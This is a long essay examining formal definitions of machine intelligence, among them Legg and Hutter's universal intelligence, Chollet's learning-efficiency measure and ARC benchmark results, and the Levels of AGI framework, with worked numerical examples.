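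Legg and Hutter doubted that humans would do especially well. A person should manage very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and some learning algorithms might match human performance. In an experiment that supports this doubt, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns the value of each action in each situation, in small worlds with 3, 6 or 9 states and random connections between them. People did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness, who describe the result, suspect that these random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

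### What the formula removes and what it keeps

The formula contains no language, particular senses or human scores. It needs only an agent's rewards, whereas Sritriratanarak and Garcia's formula needed a view of the system's internal model. Legg and Hutter accept that this applies to Block's table machine. They would not care how a gigantic table of stored answers worked if it did well in a huge range of environments.

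Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved a version of this implication in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A table that stores AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period can score as close to AIXI as desired, whatever it does afterward, because the remaining rewards add so little.

Legg and Hutter describe universal intelligence as "in no way anthropocentric", but two human ingredients remain. The first is the informal definition behind the formula, which is based on what experts wrote, mostly about people. This probably matters little, because the origin of an idea doesn't limit what it applies to. People presumably got the idea of force from pushing and pulling things, but Newton's laws also apply to planets.

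The preference for simplicity is harder to justify, because part of the argument for it is that tests written by people for people reward it. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) approve of linking intelligence to performance in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. People differ enormously in what they mean by simplicity, and Dominitz and Manski know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely. They accept simplicity as a criterion for algorithms, where it concerns the amount of computation required.

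Giving less weight to more complex environments is partly a mathematical necessity. The weights must have a finite total, so only finitely many environments can weigh more than any given amount. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given number of bits, so weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows, whether or not one accepts Occam's razor. But this leaves open how fast they shrink and which environments come first, and the first ones make up most of the score. Critics also object that universal intelligence presumes value-neutrality, but the choice of weights is a problem even for someone who accepts that presumption.

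### A ranking that reverses

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter define K relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Infinitely many machines could serve as the reference. Legg and Veness compare a machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, with one that resembles Prolog, which works with logical rules. The first would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, and the second to environments with a logical structure.

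A small invented example shows the effect. Two agents, A and B, do equally well everywhere except in three environments, whose shortest programs on the first machine are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, though real programs would be longer. The second machine has an instruction for dealing cards, so its program for the card game is short, but it needs more code for coins.

| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
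|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Card game | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total on machine 1 | | | 0.4375 | 0.525 |
| Total on machine 2 | | | 0.70 | 0.2625 |

On the first machine, A's total is 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.4375, and B scores higher with 0.525. On the second machine, A scores much higher than B, though neither agent has changed. The formula has no term for how many environments an agent does well in. Someone who takes generality to mean doing well in many environments might prefer A in both cases, since A does well in two of the three.

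Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, argued that the measure can't be unbiased without some constraint on the choice of machine.

### Why the invariance theorem doesn't help

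The choice of machine usually has little effect on Kolmogorov complexity itself. A universal machine can run programs written for another machine if it first reads a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the resulting invariance theorem: for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that the complexity of any string differs by at most c bits between them. If c is 100, the difference is negligible for a string with a complexity of a billion bits.

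Similarly, a predictor that uses these weights makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of bits, and switching machines changes the limit only by a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in this field always prove theorems that hold for every universal machine, so they treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant.

Universal intelligence isn't protected in the same way, because changing a program's length by a constant number of bits changes the environment's weight by a constant factor. A hundred extra bits divide the weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In the example above, no program's length changed by more than 2 bits, but the resulting factor of 4 was enough to reverse the ranking. The constant is negligible for long programs, but those have very little weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost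 all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the others.

Acting also differs from predicting. A predictor sees the next bit whether or not its forecast was right, so it can correct its errors, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If the weighting leads the agent to avoid an action, it may never find out that the action was good. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not the value of those it avoids.

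### The dogmatic weighting

Leike and Hutter used this weakness to find out how badly AIXI could do. They start with any policy that a program can carry out, such as always doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it receives no reward from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

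They then define a new weighting that gives half of the total weight to this environment and a small share, ε/2, to the ordinary mixture. Every environment keeps some weight, so the new weighting is as legitimate as the old one. They call it dogmatic because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

If ε is 0.01, AIXI gives the hell environment a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent. Deviating from the policy earns nothing there and at most 1 in the remaining cases, so AIXI expects at most 0.0099 from it. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience can't correct this, because an agent that follows the policy observes exactly the same things in the hell environment as in the ordinary mixture.

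Several results follow:

- If the policy is one of the worst available, AIXI with a dogmatic weighting imitates it. On the original machine, its score can be as close as one likes to the lowest possible.
- An ordinary AIXI can do just as badly if the measure changes instead. Suppose an environment pays nothing for ever after AIXI's preferred first action and the full reward for ever after any other. If it has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that opens differently scores at least 0.999.
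- For any computable policy, some weighting gives it almost the highest score that any agent can get. Even doing nothing can come out as nearly the most intelligent behaviour.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", which is stronger than what they prove. Every computable policy has some machine that favours it, but it doesn't follow that every machine is an equally reasonable choice. Their results also concern agents that start the test without training. Legg and Veness hold that AIXI would score highly on any machine if agents could first train on sample environments. That seems plausible, since the agent could learn from the samples which environments the test favours, but its score would then partly reflect that prior knowledge.

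### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, leads to the same lesson without any reference machine. It concerns optimisation, the search for the best among many possible solutions. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) summarises the theorem as saying that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

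In a game with three closed boxes, one strategy can beat another only if some arrangements of the boxes' contents count more than others. Each box contains a prize or nothing, and a player may open two of them. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. If all eight count equally, the player finds at least one prize in six of them whichever boxes they open, even if they choose the second box based on what was in the first. Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always have the same contents, which leaves four ways to fill the three boxes. A player who opens boxes 1 and 3 finds a prize in three of the four cases, but a player who opens boxes 1 and 2 finds one in only two. If boxes 1 and 3 always match instead, opening boxes 1 and 2 is better.

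Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all environments have equal weight, while their measure weights them unequally. This is correct, but it means that one agent can outrank another on average only because the weights are unequal. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) adapts the measure to finite state machines, which are simpler than universal computers, and proves a no-free-lunch result for that version.

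The theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence in the actual world. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly concludes that intelligence is suited only to problems found in worlds with regularities. In a world where any event could follow any other, no agent would gain from learning. Our world has regularities, but so do countless others, and an agent that does well in one may do badly in another.

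### Trying to avoid the choice

One response is to look for a natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting how many states and symbols the machine may have. That would exclude the most contrived machines but leave many simple ones, and it relies on a particular measure of simplicity. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice from how easily machines simulate one another. He gave one machine a higher probability of simulating another when the translator between them was short. He then looked for a distribution over machines that would stay the same as the simulations continued, but no such distribution exists.

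Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from an agreed machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the agreed machine. Their calculations also suggest that a limit on translator length would exclude machines that favour complicated policies more easily than machines that favour stupid ones. With ε at 0.01, a translator of at most 7 bits lets the dogmatic machine run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but a stupid policy such as doing nothing takes very little code.

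One could also rank agents without weights, placing one above another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Decision theorists use this rule to discard bad options. Dominitz and Manski describe it as nearly uncontroversial, but they add that there is no single best way to choose among the options that survive. Leike and Hutter prove that the rule discards no policy when agents are compared across all computable environments. Wherever two policies choose different actions, some computable environment rewards the first for its choice and punishes the second, so even AIXI doesn't rank above an agent that does nothing.

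A weaker requirement is that an agent should eventually come close to the best possible performance in every environment, at least on average over time. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that meets this requirement on any reference machine. But an agent either meets the requirement or doesn't, and nothing it does in any finite period affects the result. An agent may even meet it by walking into an inescapable trap, because it then only has to behave optimally inside the trap. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it calculates to be very harmful or dangerous, which few people would consider intelligent.

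José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, asks the solver to complete sequences. One item asks for the letter that comes after a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. The test includes only sequences for which one rule is much simpler than all the alternatives, which makes the correct answer less sensitive to the choice of machine. People have taken the test, with plausible results. But the solver only completes sequences and never acts, so the test can't measure exploration, which Legg and Veness consider an important part of intelligence.

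### A test made of random programs

Legg and Veness chose a simple machine and used it to build a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Its environments are random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. A computer generates symbols until the program is complete, then runs it with the agent. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so simple environments appear more often and nobody has to calculate K. In each round, the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation.

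The researchers added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a round and those that never read or wrote anything. One bit at the start of each program determines whether all the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

The researchers tested six agents. Random ignores everything, and Freq tracks the average reward of each action but ignores observations. Three agents used versions of Q-learning, called Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ). HLQ(λ), the most advanced of these, adjusts its own learning rate. The sixth agent, MC-AIXI, is an approximation of AIXI that a computer can run. Most agents played 10,000 sampled environments, each lasting 100,000 rounds in the longest version of the test. Random scored zero, and the others ranked in the expected order, from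 lowest to highest, of Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. In shorter runs all scores fell and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order. When the researchers let MC-AIXI search further ahead, its score rose consistently.

The agents' order also stayed the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 2 to 20, swapped the positions of reward and observation, and raised the limit on computation. This is encouraging, but these machines are all versions of BF and probably resemble one another much more than Lisp resembles Prolog. Legg and Veness say that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried. They also judged the test by whether it agreed with their expectations about which agents were more intelligent. Agreement shows that the weighting isn't perverse, but it would be hard to use a test judged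 this way to overturn those expectations.

### Whether the weighting must come from humans

A definition that averages over environments needs a weighting, and neither the invariance theorem nor any of these repairs determines a unique one, so somebody has to choose one. The theorems don't imply that this choice must favour people, because they aren't specific to humans. The dogmatic construction works equally well for the policy of a person, an octopus or a thermostat, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to any searcher.

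Making such a test useful tends to make it depend on humans again. Legg and Veness suggest that, if the reference machine is complex, it should closely resemble the structure of the real world, so that the weight of each challenge reflects how likely an agent is to meet it. But a bat, a deep-sea worm and a program that trades shares meet very different challenges in the same world, so the designer must decide which agents' encounters to count. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes a more common approach. It replaces the infinite sum in Legg and Hutter's formula, which nobody can compute in practice, with a finite list of tasks, each weighted for difficulty. Anyone who uses this version has to choose the tasks, and human tasks are the easiest to think of.

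A weighting that people choose can still put them at a disadvantage. Legg and Veness chose the programming language BF largely because programs in it are easy to generate. When they looked through the environments it produced, many of those with programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

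## Scoring how efficiently a system learns

Universal intelligence adds up the reward an agent collects, but the formula has no term for what the agent knew or practised before the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) built his definition around this prior knowledge and practice, arguing that skill is weak evidence of intelligence until we know how the system acquired it.

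### How developers buy skill

Chollet holds that developers can give a machine skill at a task without making it any better at handling new situations. One way is for an engineer to solve an IQ-test puzzle and write the solution as a program. The program gets the right answer, but Chollet thinks it is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. T. G. Evans did something like this in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests.

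Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has met in a video game together with a good move, then respond to each new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. With enough recorded play it could master any video game, but no amount of data would let it handle situations that differ much from the stored ones. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. His example was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

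Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used general abilities to learn it. It is not good evidence in a machine that became good at chess in some other way. Block addressed the same problem with his table machine by considering the processing inside it. Chollet instead considers what the machine started with and how much practice it had. A fair test therefore needs tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, who could otherwise solve them in advance.

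### The formula and a worked comparison

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, which he calls the scope. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over the scope of [ value × skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

Value is a weight for each task, and Chollet says openly that it is subjective. He measures the last three terms against the shortest program that performs the task well enough (the solution, for short):

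- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. Information counts only if the system hasn't absorbed it yet. If a fast learner picks up everything useful in 10 rounds and a slow learner needs 100, the fast learner's other 90 rounds add nothing to its experience.
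- Difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has the untrained system and the simplest program that gets everything right in training.

Chollet illustrates difficulty with points on a line. In training, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails the test, where the correct label for −0.1 is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. When the simplest rule that fits the training also passes the test, the task has zero difficulty and adds nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, wanted agents to benefit from betting on simple explanations.

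Suppose that three systems learn a card game and all reach a skill of 0.9. The solution is 1,000 bits long, and the value of the game is 1. The fast learner starts with 200 bits of the solution and needs 100 hands of practice, which give it 300 bits of relevant information. The slow learner starts with the same 200 bits but needs 1,000 hands, because it absorbs so little from each one. It meets the same information repeatedly, and this adds up to 1,300 bits. Developers have written most of the strategy into the third system, which leaves little for it to work out. All the numbers are invented:

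| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.30 |
| Mostly built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.09 |

The three systems would tie in a card tournament. Building the strategy into the third system lowers its learning-efficiency score in two ways, because it adds prior knowledge and makes what remains to be learned less difficult.

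The formula leaves out computation, time and energy, which Chollet lists as possible additions. A system that needs a year of calculation to learn a game from ten hands therefore scores the same as one that needs a second. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises a more basic doubt about whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill. An experienced doctor who learns slowly in old age may still diagnose illnesses that nobody else can, and most people would call that intelligent. Psychologists call the use of acquired knowledge crystallised intelligence and the ability to solve new problems fluid intelligence. Chollet's formula concerns fluid intelligence, and he presents it as a useful guide for research rather than the one true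 definition.

### Why Chollet wants a human scope

Chollet starts from the no-free-lunch theorem. If no learner is better than another across all possible problems, every intelligence is specialised, including ours. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb Everest, which is far more than evolution prepared us for, but would die at once in most of the universe. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They do well at navigation puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three, and can't solve them in four.

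A test therefore has to specify a scope, and Chollet argues that for now it should include only human-relevant tasks, because they are the only ones we can meaningfully assess. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and considers a human frame of reference both legitimate and necessary.

The theorem supports the need for some scope, but it doesn't show that the scope must be human. To argue that it must be, Chollet relies on his practical claim about what people can assess. Legg and Veness's test is a partial counterexample, because it ranked agents in environments that its designers often couldn't understand. But they could check the ranking only against their own expectations, which gives Chollet some support. His phrase for the scope, "human experience", is also vague.

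Within a shared scope, Chollet wants to compare systems that have similar prior knowledge and reach the same level of skill, so that the one that needed less experience counts as more intelligent. He takes the prior knowledge from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, which describes what people bring into the world at birth:

- Objects hold together, persist over time and affect each other by contact.
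- Some objects are agents that pursue goals efficiently.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and an outside.

A test based on core knowledge shouldn't use language, arrows, or pictures of cats and dogs, because people have to learn what these mean. Chollet notes that humans share most core knowledge with other species, especially other primates. The core knowledge list therefore ties his test to humans less closely than the scope does, though a mind that evolved without solid objects would still be at a disadvantage.

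### The first two ARC benchmarks

Chollet turned these ideas into the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1, whose coloured-grid puzzles Roitblat criticised. It has 1,000 puzzles, of which 200 were private. In one, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one, and in another, the solver counts shapes and picks the most common. The solver sees about three examples and must then produce an output grid of the right size with every cell correct. Chollet made most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer could work out the program behind automatically generated ones.

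An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, not a result of the formula. The test uses new puzzles with few examples to try to hold prior knowledge and experience constant. In 2019, Chollet conceded that he hadn't measured how hard it was to generalise to the puzzles or shown that scores predicted anything outside the test. He also warned that the puzzles might be solvable through shortcuts.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20 per cent of the private puzzles, while all the entries together solved 49 per cent, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score reached only about 34 per cent. Progress came when developers let systems adapt during the test, by searching for answers or by training further on the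 puzzle in front of them. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with much more computation. Estimated costs for the second run range from about $3,500 to $20,000 a puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in each puzzle. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people in supervised sessions and paid them $5 for each correct solution. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some part of it. People's occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship to their performance, which supports the claim that the puzzles need little specialised knowledge. But selecting puzzles by whether people can solve them also makes the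 test depend on humans in a way that core knowledge doesn't require, because it excludes any puzzle that machines could solve and people couldn't.

The official human score on ARC-AGI-2 is 100 per cent, but this means only that each puzzle was solved by at least two people. On average, 75 per cent of attempts at a puzzle succeeded, and people solved 66 per cent of the test grids they attempted. The 98 per cent listed for ARC-AGI-1 is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles, so comparing it with the 100 per cent would wrongly suggest that ARC-AGI-2 is easier for people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the human score on ARC-AGI-2 should be about 53 per cent.

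Machines caught up quickly on both benchmarks, as the scores (in per cent) show. The first three rows come from Chollet and colleagues, the next two from Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, and the last from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| System | Date of system or score | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
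| Icecuber, competition winner | 2020 | 17.0 | 1.6 |
| ARChitects, competition winner | 2024 | 56.0 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI's o3, public version | May 2025 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 96 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 90.4 |

Smaller systems that run offline under the competition's limits on computation took longer. In 2025, the best of them solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams passed 85 per cent in December 2026. The best entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent and won what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

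These percentages can't rank the systems by intelligence as Chollet defines it, because they don't take practice into account. Vahdati and colleagues found that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24 per cent. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small model designed around the layout of the grids and trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, as one would expect if its skill came from built-in knowledge and practice. CompressARC, a program that trains only on the puzzle it is solving, scored 20 to 34 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet's formula might well place it above systems with much higher scores.

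The benchmark's organisers do report another kind of efficiency, by giving the cost alongside the score. In ARC Prize (2025), the winning entry scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle, and the best commercial model of the time scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20. These costs cover computation during the test, which Chollet's formula omits, but not training, where most of the practice takes place. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, comes closer to Chollet's definition because its scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people.

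### What Pfister and Jud make of o3's score

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud accept Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that o3's 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 shows how far massive trial and error can go on one type of problem, not that o3 is intelligent. All the rules in ARC combine a small number of basic operations, such as mirroring, counting or recolouring. Each puzzle has a single correct answer and comes with examples, so a solver can try any number of combinations and check each one before submitting an answer.

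Most problems don't allow this. Pressing the wrong buttons on an unfamiliar coffee machine spoils the drink. A robot can rehearse grasping a cup in a simulation only if its developers know enough about cups and hands to build one. Pfister and Jud conclude that trying out ready-made operations can't be the basis of AGI.

Their description is also a problem for Chollet. They say that solving an ARC puzzle means finding the simplest rule that fits the examples. If so, the puzzles have a difficulty of zero in his formula, and solving them shows no intelligence. Chollet expected that the simplest rule would often fail on the test grid, but he never measured how often.

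The argument about trial and error has weakened since o3. Vahdati and colleagues report that a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at about $12 a puzzle, down from their estimate of $4,500 for o3. They attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel, which suggests the model needed much less trial and error. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute-force search, and models have now passed 90 per cent on it. Even on ARC-AGI-3, where each attempt uses up actions, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Developers could still have raised these scores by training on similar puzzles, but that is a separate objection.

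### Testing in randomly generated worlds

Pfister and Jud want to measure intelligence without limiting it to a human scope. By their definition, an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. Their proposed benchmark would place each system in, say, ten worlds it knows nothing about beforehand, and never in the same world twice. In one, it might control a robot on a simulated Mars and build housing for astronauts. In another, it would have an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and try to produce a certain chemical element. In a third, it would have no body and could only predict what happens next.

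Pfister and Jud reply to Chollet that a test doesn't need a scope that people can understand, as long as somebody can measure how well the system achieves the goal. They also think that relying on core knowledge would do harm, because it conveys a very particular view of the world, even though it seems basic to us. A system with built-in assumptions about cause and effect would do badly in a world where those assumptions were false. They add that Chollet's list of core knowledge is incomplete even for ARC, because some puzzles use logical operations it doesn't mention, such as AND and NOT.

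Generated worlds would make it harder to gain skill through built-in knowledge or extra training data, but they would still need a weighting. A computer can generate worlds at random only by following a procedure that makes some worlds more likely than others, and the programmer chooses the procedure. Legg and Veness's random BF programs were worlds of this kind, and the choice of programming language determined which ones came up most often. Scoring ten worlds equally is also a weighting, which gives each a tenth of the total and every other world nothing. Choosing worlds that are as different from each other as possible requires a measure of difference. A four-dimensional planet might be very different from Mars by one measure and nearly the same by another, if both are the same kind of physics simulation with a few numbers changed.

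Pfister and Jud come close to saying this. They admit that people must be able to formalise and imagine the worlds and run them on existing computers, and that enough training could produce a skill suited to such worlds. They also accept that the more regularities a learning algorithm assumes, the more efficient it is in worlds that have them, but the less likely a given world is to have them. They leave open how to weigh efficiency, diversity and knowledge against each other.

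Their examples also reintroduce human interests. The housing on Mars is for astronauts, another world is a strategy game against human players, and one prediction task is about how well a new product will sell. A generator wouldn't have to include any of these, so the benchmark could depend on humans much less than ARC does. Its designers would have to choose a weighting, but they wouldn't have to base it on human life.

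### Wang's and Bennett's definitions by adaptation

Pei Wang's definition doesn't require choosing tasks. As Xu reports it, a system is intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chollet divides by prior knowledge and experience, so a system with plenty of both gets a lower score, but under Wang's definition a system that has all the knowledge and resources it needs isn't showing intelligence.

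Requiring "insufficient" resources is a stronger condition than requiring "limited" ones. Every real computer has limited memory and speed, but a chess program on a large enough machine may have all it needs for its task. Xu's own definition of intelligence requires only limited resources, so that ordinary machine learning still qualifies. By that definition, a neural network is intelligent while it trains but not afterwards if it no longer changes, and a program that only searches through possibilities is never intelligent. For general intelligence, Xu adds that the environment must be open, meaning that it can change in ways that contradict everything the system has learned, which makes limited resources insufficient.

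Neither definition refers to human tasks, senses or scores, but neither gives a way to decide which of two adapting systems is more intelligent. Xu leaves open how to measure a system's performance, so someone has to choose the metrics. A bacterium, a dog and a trading program all adapt, and comparing them would raise the questions of scope and weighting again.

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) takes up Wang's idea of adaptation and criticises both Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's as highly subjective. Bennett argues that they treat intelligence as a property of software, although software affects the world only through something that interprets it, such as a computer or a robot's body. For example, a program that steers a robot towards a shelf would steer it away if the robot's left and right motors were swapped, so no score for the program alone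 can be right for both versions of the robot. Bennett calls this mistake computational dualism, comparing the role of the Turing machine in AI research to that of the pineal gland, through which Descartes thought the mind acts on the body.

The charge of subjectivity does more damage to universal intelligence, where a few extra bits of program length can reverse a ranking. In Chollet's formula, lengths appear as shares of the solution. If the solution has 10,000 bits, a change of machine that adds 100 bits alters the figures for prior knowledge and difficulty by only a percentage point or so. The figure for experience is less stable because it adds up a small difference for every step of training, and each difference can shift. A contrived machine with the solution already built in would distort all three figures. Chollet would accept the word "subjective" anyway, but because of the value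 he attaches to each task rather than the choice of machine.

Bennett instead treats software, body and environment as one system. He defines a task as a purpose together with the means of achieving it, and one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. This needs no weights, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. A person can write a letter and a bat can catch moths in the dark, so neither can do everything the other can. Leike and Hutter had the same problem when they tried to rank agents without weights. Counting tasks would rank more pairs, but somebody would have to decide whether catching moths is one task or many.

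Bennett criticises definitions based on human-level performance as anthropocentric and hard to quantify. But he defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. If that means completing every task a scientist can, a machine would need a body very like a scientist's, because Bennett counts the body as part of the task.

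## Using human scores as the scale

Bennett's human scientist is a demanding standard, but most definitions of AGI measure machines against people in some way. Intelligence comes in degrees, so deciding whether a machine has general intelligence requires a scale to measure it and a threshold for how much is enough. These are separate choices. The freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale, but doctors chose 38 degrees as the mark of a fever because of what happens in human bodies. In definitions of AGI, people can supply the scale, the threshold or both.

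### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a scale with several thresholds. Legg was one of the group, sixteen years after he and Hutter had argued for an absolute scale. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

- Judge capabilities, not processes. A system doesn't have to think as people do or be conscious.
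- Judge both generality and performance. A chatbot that attempts everything but is often wrong isn't good enough.
- Count cognitive tasks, not physical ones. These include metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
- Count what a system could do, not what people have let it do. Otherwise its status would depend on laws and public acceptance.
- Use realistic tasks that people value, which need not mean tasks that people pay for.
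- Describe the path to AGI, not just its end, as the levels of driving automation do for cars.

The result is a grid with performance in the rows and generality in the columns:

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None by the machine alone | Calculator software | Online services where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
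| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles compare a machine only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". This label can cause confusion about where AGI begins. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Morris and colleagues classed these systems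 as narrow and as not having reached any level of AGI, although their grid lists them as general. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI", and that OpenAI's economic definition came closer to Exceptional AGI.

Human percentiles can't distinguish between systems that outperform every human. AlphaZero and Stockfish are both at level 5 for chess, even though one may well beat the other.

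The generality column is less precise than the performance rows. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must master or whether any are compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, and they proposed no benchmark. The choice of tasks can reverse the ranking of two machines. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system earns a level by reaching it on more than half of the tasks. Machine X reaches the 99th percentile on 45 of 100 tasks and the 30th on the rest, while machine Y reaches the 55th on 60 tasks and the 30th on the rest. Y is Competent and X is only Emerging. Adding 20 tasks that X does at the 99th percentile and Y does badly makes X Exceptional, because it now reaches that level on 65 of 120 tasks. Y drops to Emerging because 60 of 120 is not more than half.

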